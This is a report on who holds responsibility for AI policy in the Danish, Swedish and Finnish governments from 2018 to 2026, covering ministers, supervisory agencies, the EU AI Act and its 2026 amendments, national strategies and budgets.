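# Who is responsible for AI in the governments of Denmark, Sweden and Finland, 2018 to 2026

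## What it means to be responsible for AI in a Nordic government

As EU members, Denmark, Sweden and Finland apply the same EU law on artificial intelligence (AI), but their administrations work under quite different constitutional rules. As of 6 December 2026, political responsibility for AI lies with Christina Egelund, Minister for Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs, in Denmark, and with Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the business minister and deputy prime minister, in Sweden. Finland has no single minister for AI. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, the Ministry of Finance, and the Ministry of Transport and Communications share the work. Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, is Finland's single point of contact under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI.

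Neither the Danish nor the Swedish minister's title mentions AI, so a list of ministers is not enough to establish who is responsible for it. Egelund has held the Danish post since 3 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs (*Minister for Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs*). The post's Danish title, listed in *Regeringen Mette Frederiksen III* by Statsministeriet, the Danish Prime Minister's Office, ends in *digitaliseringsminister*, and AI comes with the digital part. In Sweden, the Government Offices' page *Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) places the minister in the Ministry of Climate and Enterprise and does not mention AI. The evidence for her AI assignment comes from the columnist Viggo Cavling, who reported in *Nya näringsministern* ("The new business minister", 2026) from the new government's press conference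 on 4 December that she has special responsibility for AI and space. Cavling quotes her on the assignment, so there is little doubt about who speaks for the government on AI. It is less certain which officials and agencies will follow the task to the new ministry.

A minister's portfolio, the set of policy areas they answer for, can change quickly. Section 14 of the Danish constitution lets the monarch, in practice the prime minister, divide duties among ministers without a vote in parliament. Sweden's prime minister also chooses ministers freely, and the government organises its own ministries. Finland's rules are somewhat more rigid. Under section 68 of its constitution, an act of parliament limits the number of ministries, and an act or a government decree divides duties among them.

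### Policy, drafting and enforcement

Being "responsible for AI" can mean three jobs. A minister sets policy, which involves choosing aims, arguing for money in the budget, representing the country at meetings of EU ministers, and answering to parliament when something goes wrong. A ministry's officials draft bills and decrees and negotiate the wording of EU acts, often years before a minister has to defend the result. An agency enforces the law by opening cases, demanding documents, ordering companies to correct or withdraw systems and, where national law allows, imposing fines.

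The three jobs can belong to different ministries. A digital minister may publish an AI strategy while a labour inspectorate under another minister checks hiring software and the justice ministry drafts the rules for police use of face recognition.

The work of drafting national legislation is also limited, because the AI Act applies directly in every member state. National parliaments cannot change its requirements for a credit-scoring system, for example. Domestic legislation mostly names the authorities, gives them their powers and sets penalties. A minister who wants softer or stricter rules for companies has to secure them at EU level.

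### Who may instruct an agency

In Denmark a minister heads the agencies below the ministry and can give them general orders or orders in a single case, unless a statute makes an agency independent. Danish data protection law makes the Danish Data Protection Agency independent, as EU law requires. Ministers can be held personally liable for how they use this power. In December 2021 the Court of Impeachment, which tries ministers for misconduct in office, sentenced the former immigration minister Inger Støjberg to 60 days in prison over an unlawful scheme under which the Danish Immigration Service separated young asylum-seeking couples without assessing each case.

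In Sweden, by contrast, the government decides collectively, at meetings that at least five ministers must attend, under chapter 7 of the Instrument of Government, the main part of the constitution. Agencies answer to the government as a whole, not to the minister whose ministry handles their budget. Chapter 12, section 2 bars everyone, including parliament, from determining how an agency decides a particular case when it applies the law or exercises public power over an individual or a municipality. Swedes call a breach *ministerstyre* ("ministerial rule"), and parliament's Committee on the Constitution investigates suspected breaches.

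The Swedish ban still lets the government direct agencies in several ways. The government appoints their heads, writes the ordinances that define their tasks and sends each agency yearly instructions with its funding. It can also order an agency to produce guidance on AI, but ministers must make that decision collectively. A minister who wants such an order therefore has to persuade colleagues, and Thand Ringqvist was describing that job when telling Cavling that AI must colour all of the government's work.

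Finland falls between Denmark and Sweden, and is closer to Sweden on enforcement. Under sections 67 and 68 of its constitution, a minister can decide many matters alone within the ministry, as in Denmark, while matters of wide importance go to the government's plenary session. But agencies below the ministry decide cases in their own name, and section 118 makes each official responsible for the legality of their own actions. Ministries steer agencies through budgets and negotiated performance targets. The Finnish constitution has no clause as explicit as Sweden's against ministers telling agencies how to decide cases, but it requires every exercise of public power to have a basis in statute, and a minister who gave such an instruction would normally lack one.

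Suppose a ranking program rejects a warehouse worker's job application. The worker suspects the program marks down people with gaps in their work history and complains to the supervisory agency, which does nothing for six months. A newspaper asks the minister why. A Danish minister in charge of an ordinary agency can demand an explanation and order the agency to take up the complaint, and parliament can then question the minister about that order. A Swedish minister would breach the constitution by giving the same order, and a careful one would decline to discuss the case. The Swedish government could give the agency more money or a clearer task, or ask parliament to change the law, but none of these would come in time to help the worker. A Finnish minister would be in much the same position as the Swedish one.

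EU law narrows the gap somewhat. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", so a Danish minister could hardly order an authority to spare a favoured company. It is harder to tell how much further the article goes. The EU's data protection regulation forbids supervisors to take instructions from anybody, but the AI Act contains no such explicit ban for market surveillance in general. A Danish order to give hiring software priority over other cases is probably compatible with the Act.

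### What the AI Act requires of each state

Under the EU's AI Act, each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use and can order corrections or penalties. It must also have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations allowed to certify high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are those with uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit or medical devices, and they must meet its strictest requirements short of a ban. One market surveillance authority must be the single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other states. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025.

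States had to have rules on penalties by the same date. The AI Act caps fines at 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and at 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. Each state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, which matters in countries where the public sector runs much of health care, schooling and welfare.

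Every state must set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before they sell it. Two or more states may run one together.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before most of it had begun to apply. The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, dates their publication to 24 July 2026 and their entry into force to 27 July. The requirements for high-risk systems would have started to bind companies six days later.

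The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies postponing those requirements partly by the lack of technical standards and partly by the states' delay in setting up authorities. Governments that had missed the 2025 deadline thus helped companies get more time. The omnibus did not extend the deadline for naming authorities.

| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
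|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| National authorities and penalties; duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General application, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
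| National regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It covers tools built to produce such images, as well as tools that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images.

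Under the new timetable, the employer and the software company have none of the AI Act's high-risk duties towards applicants until December 2027. Until then, the rejected warehouse worker has to base a complaint on data protection law, discrimination law or one of the Act's outright prohibitions. Even after that date, the company may keep selling a program that was already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as the program's design does not change significantly.

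The omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, and over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule on general-purpose models has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the courts, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, but hiring is not among them. If the developer of the underlying model also made the ranking program, the AI Office would supervise that developer, and the employer, as a separate company, would stay under national supervision.

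A national authority that suspects such a developer of an infringement can send a reasoned request to the AI Office through its single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not. For many of the most widely used AI products, therefore, no Danish, Swedish or Finnish minister directs the authority that supervises the company behind them.

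Most of the remaining amendments ease the requirements on companies. Employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure that it was sufficient. Medium-sized and slightly larger companies get simpler paperwork. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery rules. More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

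### The 2018 declaration and the Paris statement

The three governments had a common position on AI well before they were subject to the same AI law. On 14 May 2018 their ministers responsible for digital development issued the declaration *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region* with their counterparts from Norway, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, the Faroe Islands and Åland. They agreed to improve skills so that more authorities and companies would use AI, to widen access to data, and to develop ethical guidelines for when and how to use the technology. They also wanted common standards to protect privacy and security, and a prominent place for AI in EU digital policy.

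They also agreed to avoid unnecessary regulation in a fast-developing field. The declaration was not binding, and less than six years later all 27 EU member states, including Denmark, Sweden and Finland, endorsed the AI Act. The digital ministers who wrote the declaration treated AI chiefly as something their countries should use more of, and that attitude is still recognisable in 2026.

Denmark, Sweden and Finland all signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that closed the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The non-binding statement calls for AI that is open, safe and trustworthy, for wider access to it, and for attention to its energy use and its effects on work. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The European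 Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but none of the three countries had signed it individually.

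## Denmark: from a ministry of its own to a shared one

When the Nordic and Baltic ministers issued their declaration in 2018, Denmark had no digital ministry. Sophie Løhde, the minister for public sector innovation, was based in the Ministry of Finance, which also ran the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the central agency responsible for shared systems such as the national digital ID. In March 2019 the finance ministry under Kristian Jensen and the business ministry under Rasmus Jarlov jointly published Denmark's first national AI strategy. It set out six ethical principles, including human dignity and explainability, and chose health care, energy and utilities, agriculture, and transport as the sectors to start with.

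The pairing of ministries reflected the government's aims for AI, which were better value for money in public services and business growth. AI was not a main task for either minister. A new government took office in June 2019 and gave the two ministries to Nicolai Wammen and Simon Kollerup, who kept the arrangement until the end of 2022.

| From | Responsible for AI policy | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
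| March 2019 | Kristian Jensen and Rasmus Jarlov | Finance; Business |
| June 2019 | Nicolai Wammen and Simon Kollerup | Finance; Business |
| December 2022 | Marie Bjerre (Mia Wagner for two weeks in late 2023) | Digital Government and Gender Equality |
| 29 August 2024 | Caroline Stage Olsen | Digital Affairs |
| 20 January 2026 | Christina Egelund, acting | Digital Affairs |
| 3 June 2026 | Christina Egelund | Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs |

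### The digital ministry, 2022 to 2024

The Social Democrats, the liberal party Venstre and the centrist Moderates formed a coalition in December 2022 and created Denmark's first digital ministry. Marie Bjerre of Venstre led it and was also responsible for gender equality. The businesswoman Mia Wagner replaced her in late 2023 but fell ill and stepped down after 14 days, and Bjerre returned, according to *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026), an article on the Danish IT news site Computerworld.

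The digital ministry got a shorter name and kept its digital tasks when the government reshuffled its ministers on 29 August 2024. AmCham Denmark's *Danish Nominee for EU commissioner and Government reshuffle announced* (2024) reports that Bjerre went to a new ministry for European affairs, gender equality went to the environment minister, Magnus Heunicke, and Caroline Stage Olsen of the Moderates became digital minister. Describing the digital ministry as new that month is a common and understandable mistake, because the same reshuffle created three new ministries.

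AI was a modest part of the job under Bjerre. In talking points for a hearing in the 2022–23 session, published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the digital minister welcomed a debate about the dilemmas of AI and said it was crucial to realise AI's potential for growth and efficiency. In February 2024, the government and eight other parties made an agreement on digital policy that set aside 61 million kroner, about 8 million euros, for AI over four years, according to Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 29. juli 2024*, the digital ministry's answer to a Conservative member of parliament.

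### Caroline Stage Olsen

Stage Olsen therefore inherited a budget and an unfinished AI plan. The new minister had been head of politics at the Moderates until July 2024 and had earlier worked in government affairs at the tobacco company BAT for six years, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official biography, *Minister for Digital Affairs*.

The plan appeared later in 2024 as *Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, and its projects included AI models for the Danish language. In June 2025, the Digital Taskforce for Artificial Intelligence released *More time for what truly matters*, a vision for AI in the public sector that aimed to take routine work off public employees. The government works with the associations of Danish municipalities and regions in the taskforce. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists both documents in its *Publications*.

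The taskforce wrote that public bodies must use AI ethically, transparently and with respect for fundamental rights. Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked which ethical principles it would apply. Digitaliseringsministeriet's reply, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 19. juni 2025*, opens by restating that the government wants AI to develop ethically and responsibly.

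Stage Olsen had more influence over EU rules than most digital ministers because Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2025. The minister chaired meetings of EU digital ministers and had to find compromises on digital legislation. That July, Stage Olsen told Kroet in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister* that the Commission's coming simplification package should cover the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. "There are no sacred cows here," the minister said, adding that it would be "stupid" not to cut reporting demands where possible.

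Before the interview, Stage Olsen had already backed the AI Act's principles in a written answer of 9 May 2025, published in Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2025), calling the Act an important step towards a common framework for unacceptable and high risks. She was also open to simplifying it and to postponing its dates if standards were not ready. The digital omnibus rests on much the same argument, but it is hard to say how much of that was Danish influence, since more than 40 chief executives of European companies were asking for a two-year pause in the same month as the interview. Stage Olsen denied that American pressure lay behind the idea and told Kroet that Europe had to simplify its rules "for our own sake".

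### The AI Act law of 2025

The minister's most lasting domestic act may be a short law. Stage Olsen presented the bill to parliament on 26 February 2025 as a framework for supervising prohibited AI practices (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). The digital committee recommended it on 30 April with two amendments from the minister (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025), and parliament passed it on 8 May. It took effect on 2 August 2025, the EU's deadline.

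*Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Retsinformation, 2025), the Danish law that supplements the EU's AI regulation, names three authorities. The Danish Agency for Digital Government is the notifying authority and the single point of contact. It also shares market surveillance with the Danish Data Protection Agency and the Danish Court Administration, which runs the courts' budgets and buildings.

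| Prohibited practice | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Danish Agency for Digital Government |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Danish Agency for Digital Government |
| Harmful social scoring | Danish Agency for Digital Government |
| Untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases | Danish Agency for Digital Government |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Danish Agency for Digital Government |
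| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Danish Data Protection Agency |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or similar traits | Danish Data Protection Agency |
| Prohibited practices in the courts' administrative work | Danish Court Administration |

When a court uses AI in its judicial work, none of the three supervises it. The court itself decides whether the use is lawful, and the parties have four weeks to appeal to a higher court.

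The Danish list omits one of the AI Act's original bans, the one on live face recognition by police in public places. Denmark has an opt-out from EU cooperation on justice and home affairs, so the ban does not bind it, according to the AI Act's preamble. The opt-out also covers police use of crime prediction and biometric sorting. The Danish justice minister and parliament have a freedom on these matters that their Swedish and Finnish counterparts lack.

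The law lets supervisors demand any information they need, enter business premises without a court order, examine an AI system on the spot and call the police for help. They can order a company to comply and temporarily stop it from supplying a system that may pose a risk. But they cannot fine anyone on their own authority. Breaches are criminal offences, so a fine normally requires a court case. After negotiating with the justice minister, the digital minister may let supervisors offer a fixed fine to a company that admits the offence.

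The act is less clear about the minister's own power over the supervisors. It rules out appeals to any other administrative authority, so a company that objects to an order must go to court rather than ask the minister to reverse it. But the act does not explicitly bar the minister from instructing the Danish Agency for Digital Government, which belongs to the ministry that promotes AI. While parliament was considering the bill, Bech-Nielsen asked whether any other EU country had given the supervisory role to a government agency of this kind. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 18. marts 2025* states that the ministry based its reply on a contribution from the agency itself. Bech-Nielsen's party has been part of the government since June 2026.

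Denmark was probably the first EU member state to pass an act of parliament implementing the AI Act. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*, from a marketing trade site, reports that Denmark was the first to legislate, though Spain had already set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency by royal decree in 2023. The legal commentary *EU AI Act implementation Denmark published its national law* points out that the Danish act only organises supervision and criminal penalties.

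A wider law was meant to add supervision of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and the Danish Agency for Digital Government asked for comments on the bill in September 2025 (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025). The municipalities' association, KL, replied in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) that a clear, unified structure was essential and that several market surveillance authorities could cause confusion. That is a practical worry for a municipality, which may use AI in schools, job centres and elderly care at once.

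On 14 July 2026, less than three weeks before the proposed start date, Retsinformation still listed the 2025 act as in force in its narrow form. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes rules on the other parts of the AI Act as still to come. The omnibus has since made those rules less urgent by postponing the high-risk duties, but it also added the ban on tools that make sexual images without consent. The penalties in the July text cover only the seven older bans, so Denmark needed to amend the act before a court could fine anyone under it for breaking the new ban.

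### Supervision so far

The Danish Data Protection Agency and the Danish Agency for Digital Government were early to offer companies a regulatory sandbox, according to the legal guide Chambers. Other authorities have relied on advice. In May 2024, for example, the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority published recommendations on good practice for AI in finance, according to Legal 500, another legal guide.

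The first supervision under the AI Act came in 2026. Computerworld's *Morgen-briefing* (2026) reported on 15 September that nobody had found an unlawful practice. This is only partly reassuring, because the bans cover extreme uses that few Danish organisations would knowingly adopt, while more ordinary systems, where mistakes are more likely, fall outside the current act. The Danish Agency for Digital Government could intervene today if an employer used software to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, but not if a program ranked a warehouse worker's application too low.

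### The merger of June 2026

Stage Olsen went on maternity leave in January 2026. Christina Egelund, the minister for higher education and science and a fellow Moderate, also became acting digital minister on 20 January, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*. After an election in March, the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates and the Social Liberals formed a government on 3 June, which merged the two ministries under Egelund. Stage Olsen won a seat in parliament but no ministerial post.

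At the handover, the outgoing minister, Stage Olsen, called the merger wrong and complained that digital policy would become an add-on in a larger ministry. "Digitalisation is not a niche area," Stage Olsen said, according to Computerworld, citing the newspaper Berlingske. Egelund disagreed, telling the broadcaster TV 2 that the two fields overlapped politically and professionally. Egelund sees AI as an area where research and digitalisation meet, and as already part of students' daily lives.

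The universities mostly took Egelund's side. Anders Bjarklev, president of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), welcomed the merger in a DTU statement, though a university has an obvious interest in a minister with a bigger portfolio. The political scientist Rune Stubager made a better argument in *New government*, an article in Aarhus University's newspaper, Omnibus. Stubager pointed out that Egelund had joined the government's coordination committee, where ministers allocate money, and now ranked seventh among them. A digital minister with a seat there may achieve more than one with a separate ministry and no seat. But Egelund has to divide that influence among universities, research and digital policy, and Stage Olsen's objection would become stronger again under a lower-ranked successor.

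### What the new coalition promised

The programme that the government published in June has a chapter on AI (Regeringen, 2026). The engineers' union, IDA, searched it for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 51 hits, compared with none in the 2022 programme (*Denmark gets its first technology-focused government*). The coalition estimates that if AI raised annual productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, Denmark could be 30 to 60 billion kroner richer after ten years.

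Most of the promises are about adopting AI faster. The government wants a fund to speed up AI in the public sector, more supercomputer capacity, and a digital health assistant by 2028 for citizens who agree to share their data. It also wants a general legal basis under data protection law for public authorities' use of AI. That could matter more than the fund, because an authority that is unsure whether it may process personal data will often drop a project. The legal basis would also remove a point at which somebody has to justify each new use.

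AI is expected to free at least 30,000 full-time equivalents of public employees' work for other tasks. The union DM fears that the government will collect the savings before they have been achieved. In Computerworld's *Finansministeren efter AI-kritik* (2026), published on 4 December, the finance minister, Peter Hummelgaard, insisted that the state must run more efficiently and that its administration should be smaller. This emphasis differs from freeing time for other work. It also means that the Ministry of Finance, which gave up the digital agency in 2022, still has a large say in what public employers do with AI.

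In the first months as minister, Egelund focused on education and computing power. B.T.'s *Minister vil have strategi for brug af kunstig intelligens på uddannelser* (2026) reported on 24 July that Egelund called an AI strategy for educational institutions a main priority, after external examiners at Copenhagen Business School had warned about students' use of AI. In August Egelund backed the Commission's plan for seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Denmark offered up to 750 million kroner over five years to host one or join one abroad, according to Computerworld's *Christina Egelund åbner for AI-gigafabrikker på dansk jord* (2026). The full amount would be about ten times as much per year as the whole AI effort agreed in 2024.

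### What Danish ministers have said about the risks

Danish digital ministers raise the risk of dependence on large foreign technology companies more often than any other. Stage Olsen's ministry published a report on big tech as digital infrastructure in 2024 and another on tech giants, AI and misinformation in 2025. Egelund wrote in August 2026 that Denmark is "far too dependent on buying solutions outside Europe", and that such products bring values on transparency and democracy that do not necessarily match Danish ones. The gigafactory is an answer to this worry about who owns the technology, but a European model trained there could still be unsafe.

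The June 2026 programme describes a "fundamental doubt" about whether people can trust information, and a danger that biased algorithms will manipulate citizens. It also lists changes to jobs and education, children's declining well-being and the rapid military use of AI in Ukraine. The coalition promises to take an active part in "global regulation" of AI but does not specify what that regulation should contain.

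Stage Olsen's main theme in the EU was protecting children online. "I will use the presidency to put this on top of the agenda," the minister told the European Parliament in July 2025, and Denmark sought mandatory age verification. That October most EU governments signed the Jutland Declaration, a non-binding Danish initiative with the same aim. The new coalition wants an age limit of 15 for social media, without the exemption that would have allowed parents to let their children join from 13.

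Another minister has been mainly responsible for deepfakes. In July 2025 the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, sought European support for a ban on sharing digital imitations of people's personal characteristics. Kroet's report that Denmark had already adopted such a bill was evidently premature, since the coalition still promised to introduce one in its programme of June 2026.

In November 2023 the Conservative MP Mona Juul asked what the digital minister expected to happen to society if AI surpassed human intelligence, and whether Denmark should regulate at once. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF) stillet den 9. november 2023* describes this "singularity" as a theoretical point after which some believe development becomes irreversible and self-reinforcing.

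Egelund has made no known statement on humans losing control of advanced AI. The nearest is a speech to the digital branch of the Confederation of Danish Industry on 25 August 2026, which Computerworld covered in *Digitaliseringsminister Christina Egelunds AI-visioner for Danmark* (2026). Egelund said people had feared machines would take over when the steam engine and the computer arrived, and now feared the same of AI. The minister then cited Elon Musk's forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence in about five years. Others cite that forecast as a reason for caution, but Egelund used it to argue for investing sooner: "We will not sit in the back row of Elon Musk's rocket." The minister concluded that digitalisation must take up much more of the government's programme than before.

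## Sweden: from the Minister for Public Administration to the business minister

Since 2018, five ministers in four ministries have led Sweden's AI policy. Sweden had a digital minister well before Denmark created a digital ministry in December 2022, but dropped the title that October.

| From | Responsible for AI policy | Post | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Peter Eriksson | Housing and Digital Development | Enterprise and Innovation |
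| January 2019 | Anders Ygeman | Energy and Digital Development | Infrastructure (from April 2019) |
| November 2021 | Khashayar Farmanbar | Energy and Digital Development | Infrastructure |
| October 2022 | Erik Slottner | Public Administration | Finance |
| 4 December 2026 | Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist | Business; deputy prime minister | Climate and Enterprise |

### The digital ministers, 2018 to 2022

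Peter Eriksson of the Green Party was the minister responsible for digital policy when the government adopted its *National approach to artificial intelligence* in May 2018. The goal was for Sweden to lead in using the opportunities of AI to strengthen welfare and competitiveness. The document divided the work into four areas: education, research, innovation and use, and the legal and technical framework. It set a direction for later decisions but included no funding.

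Hammarskjöld (2018), in *Åsa Zetterberg får regeringsuppdrag*, reported that Eriksson and Prime Minister Stefan Löfven had set aside funds to hire Åsa Zetterberg as the government's first chief digital officer. Her task was to push through a digital strategy that aimed to make Sweden the best in the world at using digitalisation. She later became head of TechSverige, the tech companies' trade association. In September 2018 the government also opened Digg, its agency for digital government, in Sundsvall.

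The Social Democrats Anders Ygeman and Khashayar Farmanbar were each responsible for both digital policy and energy. This was a poor combination for AI at least by the winter of 2021–22, when electricity prices took up most of an energy minister's time. Farmanbar held the post for less than a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so officials under these two ministers handled the first part of the negotiations.

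### Erik Slottner in the Finance Ministry

The Christian Democrat Erik Slottner became Minister for Public Administration (*civilminister*) on 18 October 2022. His portfolio covered digital policy, municipalities and regions, consumer policy and gambling. He spent around half his time on digital issues, according to *Digitalization, AI and the Future of Sweden*, the consultancy HiQ's account of a conversation with him.

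The formal title gave so little indication of this that the ministry sometimes used another one. *Sveriges digitaliseringsstrategi 2025-2030* (Slottner, 2025), the slides for a press conference in May 2025, calls Slottner *digitaliseringsminister* (minister for digitalisation), a post that no longer existed.

Slottner had an early part in the AI Act, because Sweden held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2023 and opened the negotiations with the European Parliament that June. Ebba Busch, then business minister and deputy prime minister, also spoke for Sweden on AI, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In her speech, *Tal vid AI Impact Summit*, Busch (2026) addressed the audience as "friends of AI" and compared the technology to a vast ocean that countries must explore together. The next day, the government presented an AI strategy signed by Slottner.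 The business ministry was therefore involved in AI policy before it got the main responsibility for it.

### The AI Commission

In December 2023 the government appointed an advisory AI Commission to propose how Sweden could strengthen its development and use of AI sustainably and safely. Its chair, Carl-Henric Svanberg, had been chief executive of the lock maker Assa Abloy and of Ericsson, had chaired BP, and at the time chaired the truck maker Volvo. The commission wrote as if Sweden were losing ground in AI. It had until the summer of 2025 but judged the matter too urgent to wait, and handed over its report in November 2024. The report later appeared as SOU 2025:12 in the official series of government inquiries.

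The commission made 75 proposals and estimated that they would cost 12.5 billion kronor (about 1.1 billion euros) over five years. The proposals included more computing power, more research and doctoral training, better access to public data, a shared AI workshop for public agencies, and a hub where everybody in Sweden could use advanced AI tools for free.

The commission's most important proposal on who should be in charge was that the prime minister lead the work personally, with a task force in the Prime Minister's Office to drive it. AI affects health care, schools, defence, energy and tax, and a junior minister in the Finance Ministry cannot settle a dispute between the ministers for two of those areas. Because the government decides collectively, only the prime minister comes close to being able to do so. But prime ministers have little time, and a task force that depends on one person's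 attention can lose influence as soon as a crisis arrives.

The commission gave less space to risk in its report, and treated it mostly as a matter of security, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and as a reason for Sweden to build up its own competence. The mathematician Olle Häggström, the best-known Swedish writer on catastrophic risks from AI, criticised the commission for largely leaving those risks out. He described the report fairly, but the government had asked for a plan to increase the use of AI, and a chair from industry was unlikely to reinterpret the task.

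### What became of the 75 proposals

In the autumn of 2025, Rashid Farivar, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, asked Slottner which of the proposals the government had started or carried out, which it was still considering, and which it thought less urgent. The reply of 26 November, Finansdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:219 av Rashid Farivar (SD)*, is the closest to an official account. It gives examples of proposals the government has started or carried out and states that many other matters are being prepared, but does not identify which proposals the government thought less urgent.

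Slottner's first example was the research bill of December 2024, which included clusters of excellence, graduate schools and digital research infrastructure. The government adopted the bill within weeks of receiving the commission's report, so officials must have written most of it beforehand. The national digital strategy of May 2025 is a better example because, according to Slottner, it is partly based on the commission's conclusions.

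The budget for 2026 proposed 479 million kronor for AI and data in 2026 and estimated about 500 million a year for 2027 to 2030. The total, roughly 2.5 billion, is about a fifth of what the commission asked for. It excludes money from the research bill, but even a generous count of that money would leave the total far below the commission's request.

| Measure in the 2026 budget | What it is for |
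|---|---|
| AI workshop | The Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency help other public bodies with skills and shared AI tools |
| AI factory at Linköping University | Companies, start-ups and researchers get computing capacity; Sweden pays part of the cost |
| AI sandbox | The data protection authority, IMY, lets companies and municipalities test AI before using it |
| Data steward | A guiding function for safer and more efficient handling of information |
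| Digital Europe Programme | A larger Swedish contribution, to get more out of EU spending on AI |

The budget items that Slottner (2025) listed in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* also included AI for health care, storage and computing capacity for the National Library, and AI development at the National Archives. The government went further than the commission on techniques that let organisations share data without revealing personal details. The commission had mainly seen a need for research and guidance, but the government appointed an inquiry to prepare the use of these techniques in public administration, with shared services and draft legislation.

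The choice of the Social Insurance Agency to run half of the workshop is a little awkward. The week the commission delivered its report, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of the agency's fraud-detection model. They found that it singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners for checks more often than others. The agency may have learned useful lessons from that experience, but other agencies will want to know what they are.

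Slottner did not list the task force in the Prime Minister's Office among the measures in the reply to Farivar. Slottner's slides from October 2025 do list an "AI secretariat" among reforms. A secretariat can keep officials in different ministries informed of one another's plans, but it can hardly overrule a minister, which is the power the commission wanted to place at the centre of government.

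The government also used its yearly instructions to agencies. According to TechSverige's *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025), these required more than a hundred agencies to report in 2026 on how they could increase their capacity to use AI, and universities to report on their AI courses. Such reports cost little, but the government learns more from them about what agencies intend than about whether their services have improved. Still, a reporting requirement reaches almost the whole state at once, which a Swedish minister cannot do by giving orders.

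### The strategy of February 2026

Sweden got its first comprehensive AI strategy on 20 February 2026, more than seven years after the national approach. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Slottner both signed the foreword to *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), which gave the document more weight than a junior minister's signature alone. The main goal is for Sweden to be among the world's top ten countries in AI, and the government also wants the Nordic region to become a global leader, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026).

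AI Sweden (2026), the national centre for applied AI, welcomed the clear goals but warned that they would require courageous leadership and substantial investment. The centre is partly state-funded, so it has an interest in a bigger budget. Its warning is still reasonable, given how far the 2026 budget was below the commission's figure.

The action plan that came with the strategy, Regeringskansliet's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, partly records earlier decisions. It lists, for example, extra money from the 2025 budget for the mapping authority's geodata platform, which makes public map data available and could support AI applications. It also lists an order to the financial management authority to develop a framework for guidance on impact assessments, drawing on Digg's knowledge of AI. Readers who want to know what changed in February 2026 have to separate the new measures from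 those already under way.

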